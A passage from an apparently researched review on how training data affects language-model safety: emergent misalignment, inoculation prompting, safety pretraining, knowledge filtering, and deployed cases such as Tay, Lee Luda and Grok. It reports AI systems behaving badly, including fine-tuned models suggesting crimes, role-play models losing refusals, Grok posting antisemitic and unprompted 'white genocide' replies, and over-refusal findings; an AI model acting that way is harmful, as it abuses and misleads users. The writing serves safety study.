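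The baseline score of 61.4 also looks strangely high for a chatbot with safety training. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, found that the original Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so its risk score should be near the bottom of the scale. The 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples therefore probably damaged Llama's safety more than the later viral posts did, although the two studies measured safety differently.

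### Recovery, personality and scale

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model that had trained on short, popular posts. They increased the Alpaca data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contain nearly five times as many tokens as the posts. They also tried further pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The extra Alpaca data helped more, but even the best repaired model scored 17.4 points worse than the baseline on AdvBench. They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised.

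For safety, that conclusion seems too strong. A score 17.4 points above the baseline is about 79, only slightly worse than the 75.2 of the copy that trained on C4 and never saw the junk posts. The researchers also deliberately used general-purpose repair data instead of tailoring them to the tests. A developer who wanted to restore refusals would train on examples of refusals, and this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

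The paper's most striking claim is that junk posts brought out "dark traits" such as psychopathy. The evidence comes from TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire about what to do in everyday situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. After training on the same junk, Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1, and Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1, so the dramatic increase occurred in only one model. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how a chatbot will treat its users, particularly when the training has made the model worse at answering questions in general.

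The experiment also covers only one platform, and its main models have at most eight billion parameters. The team repeated the test of short, popular posts on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose accuracy on the harder science questions fell from 57.8% to 52.7%, but they report no safety score for it. The size of the effect also depends on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times lower, so that each step changed the model less, the gap between junk and control on a test of long documents shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A developer that mixed new posts with other text, used a low learning rate and then repeated its full post-training might see a much smaller effect.

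### How narrow training can change a model's character

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example sometimes changes how it behaves on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 incorrect answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and then asked them 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not behave this way.

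To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, then steered the model along each one to see which changed its behaviour. Ten features had the strongest effect, and the researchers call the strongest the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model give malicious answers, and steering the badly trained models away from it made them behave better.

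Wang and colleagues found that the passages in WebText that activated this feature most were usually quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI built WebText from links on Reddit, but the researchers used it only to interpret the feature, so the finding doesn't show that GPT-4o learned the feature from Reddit. It does support a plausible account of how source text affects a model's behaviour. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including nasty ones. If the fine-tuning examples are later easier to predict as the words of a nasty speaker, training strengthens that whole character along with the behaviour in the examples.

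The effect required a lot of bad data but was easy to reverse. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for computer code. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, before the tests detected any change in behaviour, so a developer could use it as an early warning. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and good health advice worked almost as well.

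Ordinary human writing had much less effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets of code, mathematics and general questions, some chosen for their poor content. Fewer than 1% of the models' answers were misaligned as long as the models remained coherent. A version of GPT-4o without safety training did get worse, but mainly in areas where it already behaved badly, such as recommending suicide to people who asked for advice. Flawed text from the web therefore doesn't reliably make a model malicious, at least if it has had safety training.

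*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a forum post, describes a smaller experiment on style alone. The author had a model write answers about topics from Wikipedia and then rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. The author fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 of the rewritten answers and trained a control on the polite originals. An automated judge scored both models' replies to general questions. The author read the 75 replies from the swearing model that the judge had rated worst and considered only 10 clearly malicious, compared with none from the control. Many of the others were just crude or eccentric. The model had apparently learned to write like a person who swears a lot and is sometimes unpleasant but seldom wants to harm anyone.

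Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what coarse social-media language does by itself, though it relies on one person's reading of one model's answers. The judge model marked down harmless replies for swearing even after the author had told it to ignore tone. Any study that trains a chatbot on rough posts and has another model grade the results could therefore overstate the harm.

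### Asking for rudeness during training

If training on hostile posts makes a model hostile by default, a developer might prevent this by giving the model another explanation for the hostility. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this idea with replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They chose 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic, with an average harassment score of 0.36 on the 0-to-1 scale of OpenAI's moderation tool. They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2 7B to write such replies.

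For the inoculated versions, the researchers placed an instruction before each training post, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", and left it out when they tested the finished model. The idea is that the instruction already makes a rude reply likely, so training on rude replies does less to make the model ruder in general and instead teaches it to be rude when asked.

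The researchers compared the inoculating instructions with a simpler method, training on the replies as they are and asking for good behaviour when using the model. Four of the five inoculating instructions produced less harassment than this method. The fifth, which did not, asked for a response that would "trigger a moderation API", a phrase a base model may not connect with insults. Strong wording worked better than mild wording, and irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English" did not work as well. The successful instructions also made the replies slightly more persuasive, according to a model used as a judge.

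The inoculated Reddit model scored lower for harassment even when asked to be mean, contrary to the worry that such training makes a model better at being nasty on request. Wichers and colleagues also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and found no significant difference in compliance. However, Qwen2 7B was a base model that refused few requests to begin with, so the result might differ for a chatbot with safety training.

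Inoculation also has practical drawbacks. A developer has to know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and preliminary experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. When the researchers added the instructions to non-toxic Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions in general. A developer with a large archive of mixed posts would therefore do better to add the instructions only to the hostile ones, which requires a classifier that can find them.

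### Role-play and erotic text

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a chatbot on erotic fiction or sexual role-play and then measured whether it refuses other harmful requests. This gap is serious because companies such as xAI have reportedly trained chatbots on sexual conversations. The original plan for the profanity experiment was to use sexually explicit data, but this was dropped because many of the suitable models did not reliably refuse to write such material even before the extra training.

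The nearest evidence comes from non-erotic role-play. Zhao, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each on dialogue for a different character from films, plays or real life. The average refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. They then repeated the experiment on three models with ten of the characters, and tested a method to keep the models safe.

| AdvBench requests refused (%) | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After training with the protective method |
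|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5 | 76.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 | 88.2 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.1 |

The study has no control group trained on neutral text, and some of this loss would probably have occurred with any fine-tuning. The differences between characters are more informative, because every copy went through the same procedure. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of the harmful requests. Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%, while Stephen Hawking refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine 94.0%. The loss that comes with any fine-tuning can't easily explain such a wide range, which fits better with OpenAI's account that training on a character's words also strengthens the character's other traits.

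The protective method looks for training examples that are likely to weaken refusals. For each example, the researchers calculated how much more probable the reply became when they told the original model to play the character, and how much more probable it became when they also told it to be unsafe. In symbols, for a request *x* and a reply *y*:

role score = log [*P*<sub>role</sub>(*y* | *x*) ÷ *P*<sub>original</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

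unsafe score = log [*P*<sub>unsafe</sub>(*y* | *x*) ÷ *P*<sub>original</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

If the unsafe score was higher, the researchers treated the example as risky. They still trained on it, but added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on that example. The method flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's lines and 20% of Stephen Hawking's as risky.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, and less from the choice of examples. When the researchers applied the same penalty to randomly chosen examples, Llama refused 87.3% of the requests, so random examples achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from 76.4% to 92.5%. This is encouraging for developers who want to train on rough or explicit text, because they don't need a perfect filter to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour.

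The effect of training on erotic text could plausibly fall anywhere in this range. A chatbot trained as an affectionate partner might keep most of its refusals, as the benign characters did, while one trained on stories of coercion might lose far more. There is also reason to expect some loss in either case if the original model refuses to write explicit scenes, because training it to write them directly teaches it to accept requests it used to refuse, and this might spread to other requests. Role-play as Stephen Hawking doesn't involve that kind of change, so the results for benign characters may underestimate the loss from erotic text.

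An experiment on erotic text would need a control group trained on non-sexual fiction of similar length and style, because fiction can also mislead the tests. In *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post about models fine-tuned on real datasets, an automated judge marked many of a fiction-trained model's replies as misaligned because they answered serious questions in the style of a story. Such replies are unhelpful, but that is a different failure from giving someone instructions for a crime.

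## Experiments that rewrite, label or selectively remove harmful text

Instead of deleting an abusive or explicit page from its corpus, a developer can rewrite it to keep the information and explain the harm, a method called recontextualisation, or keep the text and attach a warning label. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined these methods in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and machine-written text. They wanted the model to stay safe after later fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless examples.

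### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The team gave each page a safety score. GPT-4o mini scored a sample, and those scores served as the reference for two classifiers that were cheap enough to run on the whole corpus. One was Qwen2.5 7B, a general language model that scored pages using a written rubric. The other was a small model trained on scored examples, including 3,000 posts from 4chan to ensure that its training data contained enough toxic text. Each page received the higher of the two scores, and the team used that score to determine how to treat the page.

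| Score | Typical content under the rubric | What the team did with the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept it unchanged |
| 1 | Mild swearing or adult themes | Rewrote it |
| 2 | Minor insults, amateur medical or financial advice | Rewrote it |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, suggestive or explicit adult themes | Rewrote it |
| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity, encouragement of self-harm | Turned it into a refusal and a moral lesson |
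| 5 | Hate speech, threats, graphic sexual content involving illegal acts | Turned it into a refusal and a moral lesson |

This rubric has no clear score for lawful pornography. "Explicit adult themes" score 3 and a page with "explicit elements" scores 4, but graphic sexual content scores 5 only if it involves something illegal. An ordinary erotic story could therefore be turned into either a lesson or a refusal.

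Taking the higher score means that most mistakes rate a page as more harmful than it is. The team accepted this because they wanted to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Llama 3.1 8B, which they also tried as a scorer, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. An ordinary filter that made this kind of mistake would remove a harmless page from the corpus. In this pipeline, a harmless page with a score of 1 to 3 is rewritten and kept, but one with a 4 or 5 becomes an example of refusing, which might teach the model to refuse something harmless.

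### One page through the pipeline

One page in the corpus, from an online picture archive, showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption said that two of the Black victims were still hanging and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page was website text about comments and signing in, and nothing on the page described the killings as wrong.

The team had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page, using an instruction picked at random from a set. The instructions asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a teacher's script, and required every sentence to be safe even when read alone. The postcard page became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and their parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, connected to racism. The rewrite supplies the missing judgement but isn't entirely faithful,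 because the child describes people hanging from trees, which the caption never mentioned.

A language model instead turned pages with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker refuses the other's harmful request. If a forum user boasted about posting nude pictures of a former girlfriend and told others how to do the same, one speaker would ask for help with posting such pictures. The other would decline politely, explain that this would violate the woman's privacy, and perhaps suggest a better way to deal with the break-up. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the training data would include refusals in many settings. Llama then rewrote each dialogue as a short educational article, which in this case might be about consent.

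The final method inserted a special token, which served as a warning tag, at random points in the unsafe originals until it made up 5% of their length. The model apparently trained on both these tagged originals and the rewritten material. Because the tag never appeared in safe text, the model learned to predict it wherever the surrounding text was harmful.

That prediction can guide the model as it writes. In a procedure called Safe Beam Search, the model develops several continuations at once. At each step, it calculates how likely the tag is to come next in each continuation, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most likely text from the rest. For example, if the tag's probabilities after four continuations were 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%, the model would drop the first two, even if they were the most likely text.

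### What each part contributed

When given the beginnings of harmful texts, the base model trained with the full method continued them harmfully 11% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary base model. After post-training, which included examples of refusals for every version, this difference no longer showed, and all versions had attack success rates that Maini and colleagues describe as near zero.

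The difference came back when they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the test on requests from four standard collections. The attack success rate was 38.8% for the model with ordinary pretraining and about 8.4% for the full method. (They also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10% before the mathematics, and so not very near zero.)

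They trained versions with progressively more of the method to find out which parts mattered. Each row of the table from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
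| Plus refusal dialogues (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral-education articles | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus the warning tag | about 8% | about −12 |

The tag made the largest difference, apparently with the search procedure switched on. It had to be introduced in pretraining, because a model trained with it only in post-training had a rate of about 30% after the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain, but by their figures it brought the smallest. It might have brought a larger gain earlier in the sequence, since each figure depends on what the model had already learned.

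The paper's most quoted result is that filtering alone made the model less safe. The suggested explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but a rise of 5 points is modest when each version seems to have gone through pretraining only once. The filter was also very strict. It kept only pages with a score of 0, which meant discarding anything with a "damn", a sarcastic remark or an amateur medical tip. Blocking pornographic sites is a far smaller intervention, and this experiment provides little evidence about its effects, especially since educational web pages probably contained little pornography.

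The comparison also lacks an important control, a version that adds the refusal dialogues and moral lessons to the raw, unfiltered text. If that version had worked just as well, the improvement would be due to the refusals, and there would be little reason to rewrite or remove anything. But every version with refusals also included the safest pages and the rewritten ones.

None of this had much effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on raw text, 42.7% for the one trained only on pages with a score of 0, and 42.9% for the one trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Filtering therefore didn't make the model noticeably less knowledgeable, although Maini and colleagues warn that it might.

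The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. The researchers gave the models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, or a partial or full refusal. They conclude that the method did not make the model less helpful and may even have made it more so. But in their introduction they acknowledge "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". A developer would need to run its own test before relying on either statement.

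Rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 100 billion tokens for this project. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, and six for each token it trains on. Writing the new text would have taken about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly a quarter of the 6.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The proportion would be much smaller for a large commercial model, because Llama 3.1 8B could still do the rewriting.

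### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), including several members of the same team, tested when training should first include this material. They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. One trained on the full mixture, including the rewritten pages, refusals and tags, from the beginning. Two trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then on the full mixture. The fourth trained on safe pages throughout. The researchers also repeated the comparison without the tags.

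Under ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The two that switched partway were the safest, and remained so after post-training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that switched at 20% was the safest. With Safe Beam Search, the model that had seen the tags from the beginning was instead the safest at every stage. This makes sense because the search depends on how well the model has learned what the tag means.

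Sam and colleagues also tested the models with an automated attack like the one Li and colleagues tried on their 4chan models. Timing did not noticeably affect the attack's success under ordinary sampling, but with Safe Beam Search, the models that switched partway resisted it much better than the other two.

The study checked for side effects on harmless requests, using Alpaca instructions, and on ability. Under ordinary sampling, the models whose interventions began at 0% or 20% answered slightly more of the harmless requests than the others did. Under Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more, but more of their answers were helpful. The table shows the effect on ability.

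| Start of the interventions | Tokens trained after the start | Average on seven ability tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (from the beginning) | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe pages only) | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The averages are close, but the models trained on the rewritten pages late or not at all correctly answered only about half as many general-knowledge questions as the model trained on them from the start. This suggests the safe pages lacked some facts that the rewritten pages restored. That explanation is doubtful, though, because the earlier experiment showed no such loss on the same test, where the safe-pages model scored 34.6% and the raw-text model 35.2%.

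Models that started later also trained on less of the new material, so timing and quantity varied together. Sam and colleagues point out that quantity alone can't explain the results, because the model with the most new material wasn't the safest under ordinary sampling. This is reasonable, but they repeated the sampling of answers and not the pretraining, so small differences between neighbouring start times could be chance.

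The study shows that a model trained only on safe pages does worse than one also trained on rewritten pages and refusals. It included no model trained on unfiltered text, so it doesn't confirm that filtering makes a model less safe, though it is sometimes read that way. Only the 5-point difference in the earlier experiment is evidence on whether filtering is worse than not filtering.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

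Filtering looks far more successful when it targets specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted safeguards that fine-tuning could not easily undo in openly released models. They removed text about areas of biology that could help someone cause serious harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining 550 billion tokens.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms. The two-step version ran a classifier on documents containing at least two of the terms and removed those the classifier flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The stricter version used only the list and removed 8.4% of the documents for the main stage of pretraining. The team replaced the removed documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

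The filtered models knew much less about the subject. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer by guesswork from a multiple-choice test. On the remaining questions, filtering lowered accuracy from 43.2% to about 34%, compared with 25% for chance. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general ability.

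The filtered models also remained less knowledgeable than the unfiltered one after the team fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. In most earlier work, safeguards added after pretraining failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining for comparison.

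Rewriting did not work for O'Brien and colleagues, who had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write false versions of scientific papers on the subject. They mixed these into the last part of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than ignorance. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the subject. The researchers suspect that the papers were still full of the subject's vocabulary, which helped the models find clues in the questions.

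Filtering can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. They recommend combining filtering with a method called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal activations. This stopped the models from using such passages, but it failed once someone also fine-tuned the models.

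### Removing words instead of pages

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject left out of its training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When their filter hid individual medical tokens, a news report about an injured footballer might keep the text about the match and the crowd but have a blank marker in place of each word about the operation.

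The researchers first trained their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, as chatbots. They then fine-tuned them to respond to ordinary people's health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer everything else normally. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the fine-tuning three times.

The model trained with blank markers refused new health questions about twice as often as the model trained on everything, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical pages refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it hadn't learned which requests to refuse.

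These results seem to contradict the idea that a model has to know harmful material to refuse it properly. Rathi and Radford explain that when a whole subject is missing from the training data, the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Another of their results fits this explanation. A model that could read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the one trained on everything, and to that model the words were not entirely unfamiliar.

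The models trained on filtered data recognised medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse some and answer others.

### Why the results disagree

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data can keep a model from learning specific facts but doesn't prevent harmful tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work it out. Being abusive, or trying to help with a crime, takes no precise information. A model can learn the necessary language from almost any text and needs only the tendency to use it.

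They tested this by trying to get two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data, to comply with 250 harmful requests. Both models had learned to refuse in post-training. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt with fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained several examples of an assistant complying. Circuit breaking protected both models well. The result supports their account, but these models were a quarter of the size of the researchers' own and were trained on a different corpus. A better test would use the same corpus to train one model without a body of facts and another without a style of writing, then compare how easily the facts and the style return.

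Whether the pretraining data included refusals explains part of the disagreement. Adding them cut the attack success rate by 8.5 points in *Safety Pretraining*, and the pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* had none. But rewritten pages helped before the team added any refusal dialogues, and the models that learned to refuse health questions so well had no special refusals in their pretraining data. Refusals in pretraining data help but aren't necessary, at least when the subject to be refused has its own vocabulary.

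Removing whole pages rather than individual words may also have contributed to filtering's poor results. Rathi and Radford provide the cleanest evidence, because their models differed only in what the filter removed. A model trained without medical pages is still trained on scattered medical words from other pages, so it neither understands the subject well nor has a clear sign that the subject is unfamiliar. The model trained on the safest pages in *Safety Pretraining* may have been in a similar position. This explanation doesn't apply to *Deep Ignorance*, which removed whole documents successfully but measured only the models' knowledge.

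Much of the remaining difference between the results of *Deep Ignorance* and *Safety Pretraining* comes from how safety was measured. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model that tries to answer a dangerous question but gets it wrong counts as safe. *Safety Pretraining* used a classifier to decide whether an answer was an example of the harmful behaviour, without instructing it to consider whether the information was correct. The same wrong answer would probably count there as a successful attack. Both choices are sensible, since an incorrect recipe for a weapon does little harm, while an incompetent threat can still frighten someone. But the same filtered model could score well on one test and badly on the other.

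The differences in *Safety Pretraining* also nearly vanished after post-training and returned only when someone fine-tuned the model on other data. A company that runs its own chatbot can repeat the safety training after every change, so the choice between filtering and rewriting may matter less to it than to a developer that releases a model for others to modify.

### What this means for sexual content

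Writing a sex scene takes little special knowledge, so whether a model will do it depends mostly on its tendencies. Removing pornography from the training data may make the scene clumsy or less graphic, but it probably won't make the model refuse. A user can also restore much of what the filter removed by pasting a few explicit paragraphs into the prompt and asking for more in the same style. The success of *Deep Ignorance* is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer removes adult sites.

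Some harmful text, however, contains specific methods or facts that a model might not work out for itself. Examples include instructions for making fake nude pictures of a real person or for winning a child's trust to abuse them, and personal details about a victim. Filtering should work better against this kind of text than against erotic prose, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Hiding individual sexual words from a model during training might make it refuse too much. It might learn very reliably to refuse anything that contained those words. But if it was no better at telling erotica from contraception advice than the medical models were at telling one specialism from another, it would also refuse questions about contraception that people may be embarrassed to ask anyone else.

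Refusals and rewriting look better than filtering alone if the aim is a chatbot that declines sexual requests. The evidence is indirect, because *Safety Pretraining* reports attack success rates averaged over many kinds of harm, without separate results for sexual requests. The method would also need changes before a developer used it for this purpose. The instructions for writing refusals list "Sexual/Adult content" next to fraud and harassment, without distinguishing lawful erotica from abuse. A company that wants to allow adult fiction in some products would therefore be training its base model to refuse it.

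Another problem is that the rewriting instructions specify text suited to children of about 11 to 14. That is a reasonable way to explain a lynching, but an adult who asks about pain during sex needs a franker answer than a parent would give a child. A developer could easily request text written like a doctor's leaflet instead, and could leave accurate sexual-health pages unchanged.

Rewriting and removal can also work together. Except for the tagged version, the safer models in *Safety Pretraining* were trained on rewritten text in place of the harmful originals. A developer can therefore delete pornographic sites in bulk, which is cheap, and spend its rewriting budget on the smaller number of pages worth keeping in some form.

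## What deployed chatbots show, and what else could explain it

When a chatbot in public use writes something abusive or sexual, there are at least three possible causes besides the text it learned from, which people often blame. Post-training may have rewarded such answers, through its examples or through the people who rated the model's replies. The chatbot's instructions may have encouraged them, or a hostile post may have entered its context, which is all the text it reads before replying. The company may also have chosen to allow the material, or had no filter that would have blocked it.

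Outsiders can rarely inspect any of these directly, so they have to infer the cause from when the behaviour started, when it stopped and where it appeared.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | Time a developer needs to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The base model does it too, and so does every product built on that model | Months |
| Post-training data and ratings | It begins with a new version of the model and persists under different instructions | Days or weeks |
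| Instructions and live posts | It begins or ends when someone edits the instructions, or depends on the post the chatbot is answering | Minutes or hours |
| Product rules and filters | It differs between apps, countries or types of account that share a model | Hours or days |

These clues are better evidence of what changed than of what made the behaviour possible. A filter can block abuse that a model learned from its corpus, so a quick fix doesn't rule out the corpus as a cause. The causes also combine, because a model writes a racist reply only if it has the ability and the tendency to do so and nothing prevents it.

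### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had it praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Many of its worst tweets were users' own words, which Tay would repeat on request. Microsoft had built Tay mainly from public data that it said it had cleaned and filtered, and it blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness it had overlooked. Live input and missing safeguards therefore explain more of Tay's behavior than its original data does, though people still cite Tay as proof that social-media text corrupts a chatbot. Microsoft never published enough detail to show how much Tay also learned from its conversations that day.

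Training data clearly caused much of what went wrong with Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, launched it in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, in January 2021. Scatter Lab had collected billions of private messages through another of its apps, which analysed couples' chats. Luda picked its replies from about 100 million sentences in those messages, and some of them contained real people's names and addresses. Luda also made hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities. A filter could have caught some of these replies, but their words came directly from the data. It is much harder to trace a reply to its training data in today's chatbots, which compose new sentences.

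### How X posts reach Grok

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented recent case. xAI and the social network X have had the same parent company since March 2025. X's terms allow xAI to train Grok on public posts, though outsiders don't know how much of its training data they make up. Grok also has an account on X, and when a user tags it in a thread, it reads the thread before replying. A hateful thread can therefore affect a reply even if Grok was never trained on X posts.

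Grok's behaviour also depends on where people use it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, tested the app, the website and the X account between November 2025 and January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It found that the X account tolerated more stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app did. If both run the same model, the difference must come from instructions, context or filters.

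### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped the replies that evening and published an explanation three days later. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to an update on the night of 7 July that restored old instructions for 16 hours.

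xAI said it had run ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines in the instructions. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another asked it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The last asked for engaging replies like a human's. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. In a statement that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

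The timing supports xAI's explanation. Nobody can retrain a large model overnight and reverse the training the next day, and any X posts in Grok's corpus were there before and after those 16 hours. The explanation also fits Deng and colleagues' finding that language models were more likely to agree with a toxic remark than with a neutral one. An instruction to match the tone of a thread would strengthen that tendency.

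But the three lines seem too mild to explain everything. A person told to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation would not normally start praising Hitler, and Grok sometimes made Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a flaw in its post-training. He had also announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so the old instructions may not have been the only recent change. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations. A simple check would be to give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models. If those models stayed civil, Grok's training must have made it unusually easy to prompt into extreme replies.

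Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, from February 2025, offers some evidence about that training. It drew on interviews with xAI workers, five of whom described a training document that all "tutors", the staff who rate Grok's answers, had to review. The document set out the company's principles and how to spot bias. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied such work, thought xAI was reacting against the caution of companies like Google. Ratings of this kind could make a model more likely to give offensive answers, though the workers' accounts don't show that the ratings led to antisemitism.

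A former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Kim also says in the complaint that he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the July episode, according to a Ukrainian news report, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but if it is accurate, xAI itself may have doubted that the instructions were the whole problem.

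The restored instructions and the live threads best explain why the outburst began and ended when it did. Post-training probably explains why so little prompting was enough to trigger it. The model must have learned Nazi rhetoric in pretraining, but any large web corpus contains plenty of it, if only in history books and news reports, so the episode is no evidence that X posts in the corpus caused the outburst.

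xAI has blamed individuals or instructions for other embarrassments too. In February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A fixation that appears suddenly in unrelated conversations does look like the work of an instruction. Still, this is also the most convenient explanation for a company, because an instruction is cheap to delete and raises no questions about the model.

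### Sexual material in Grok's training

The evidence about post-training is much stronger for sexual content, although much of it comes from former employees. Business Insider (2025) reported in September that some xAI workers had encountered explicit material in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, twelve of whom described encountering explicit material, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). According to the same reporting, described in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, staff on one project worked with explicit material to train Grok's animated companions.

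The accounts of abuse material show that users asked for it and that Grok or another system sometimes generated it, but not that xAI rewarded a model for producing it. Tutors may see an illegal request because their job is to mark it as one that Grok must refuse.

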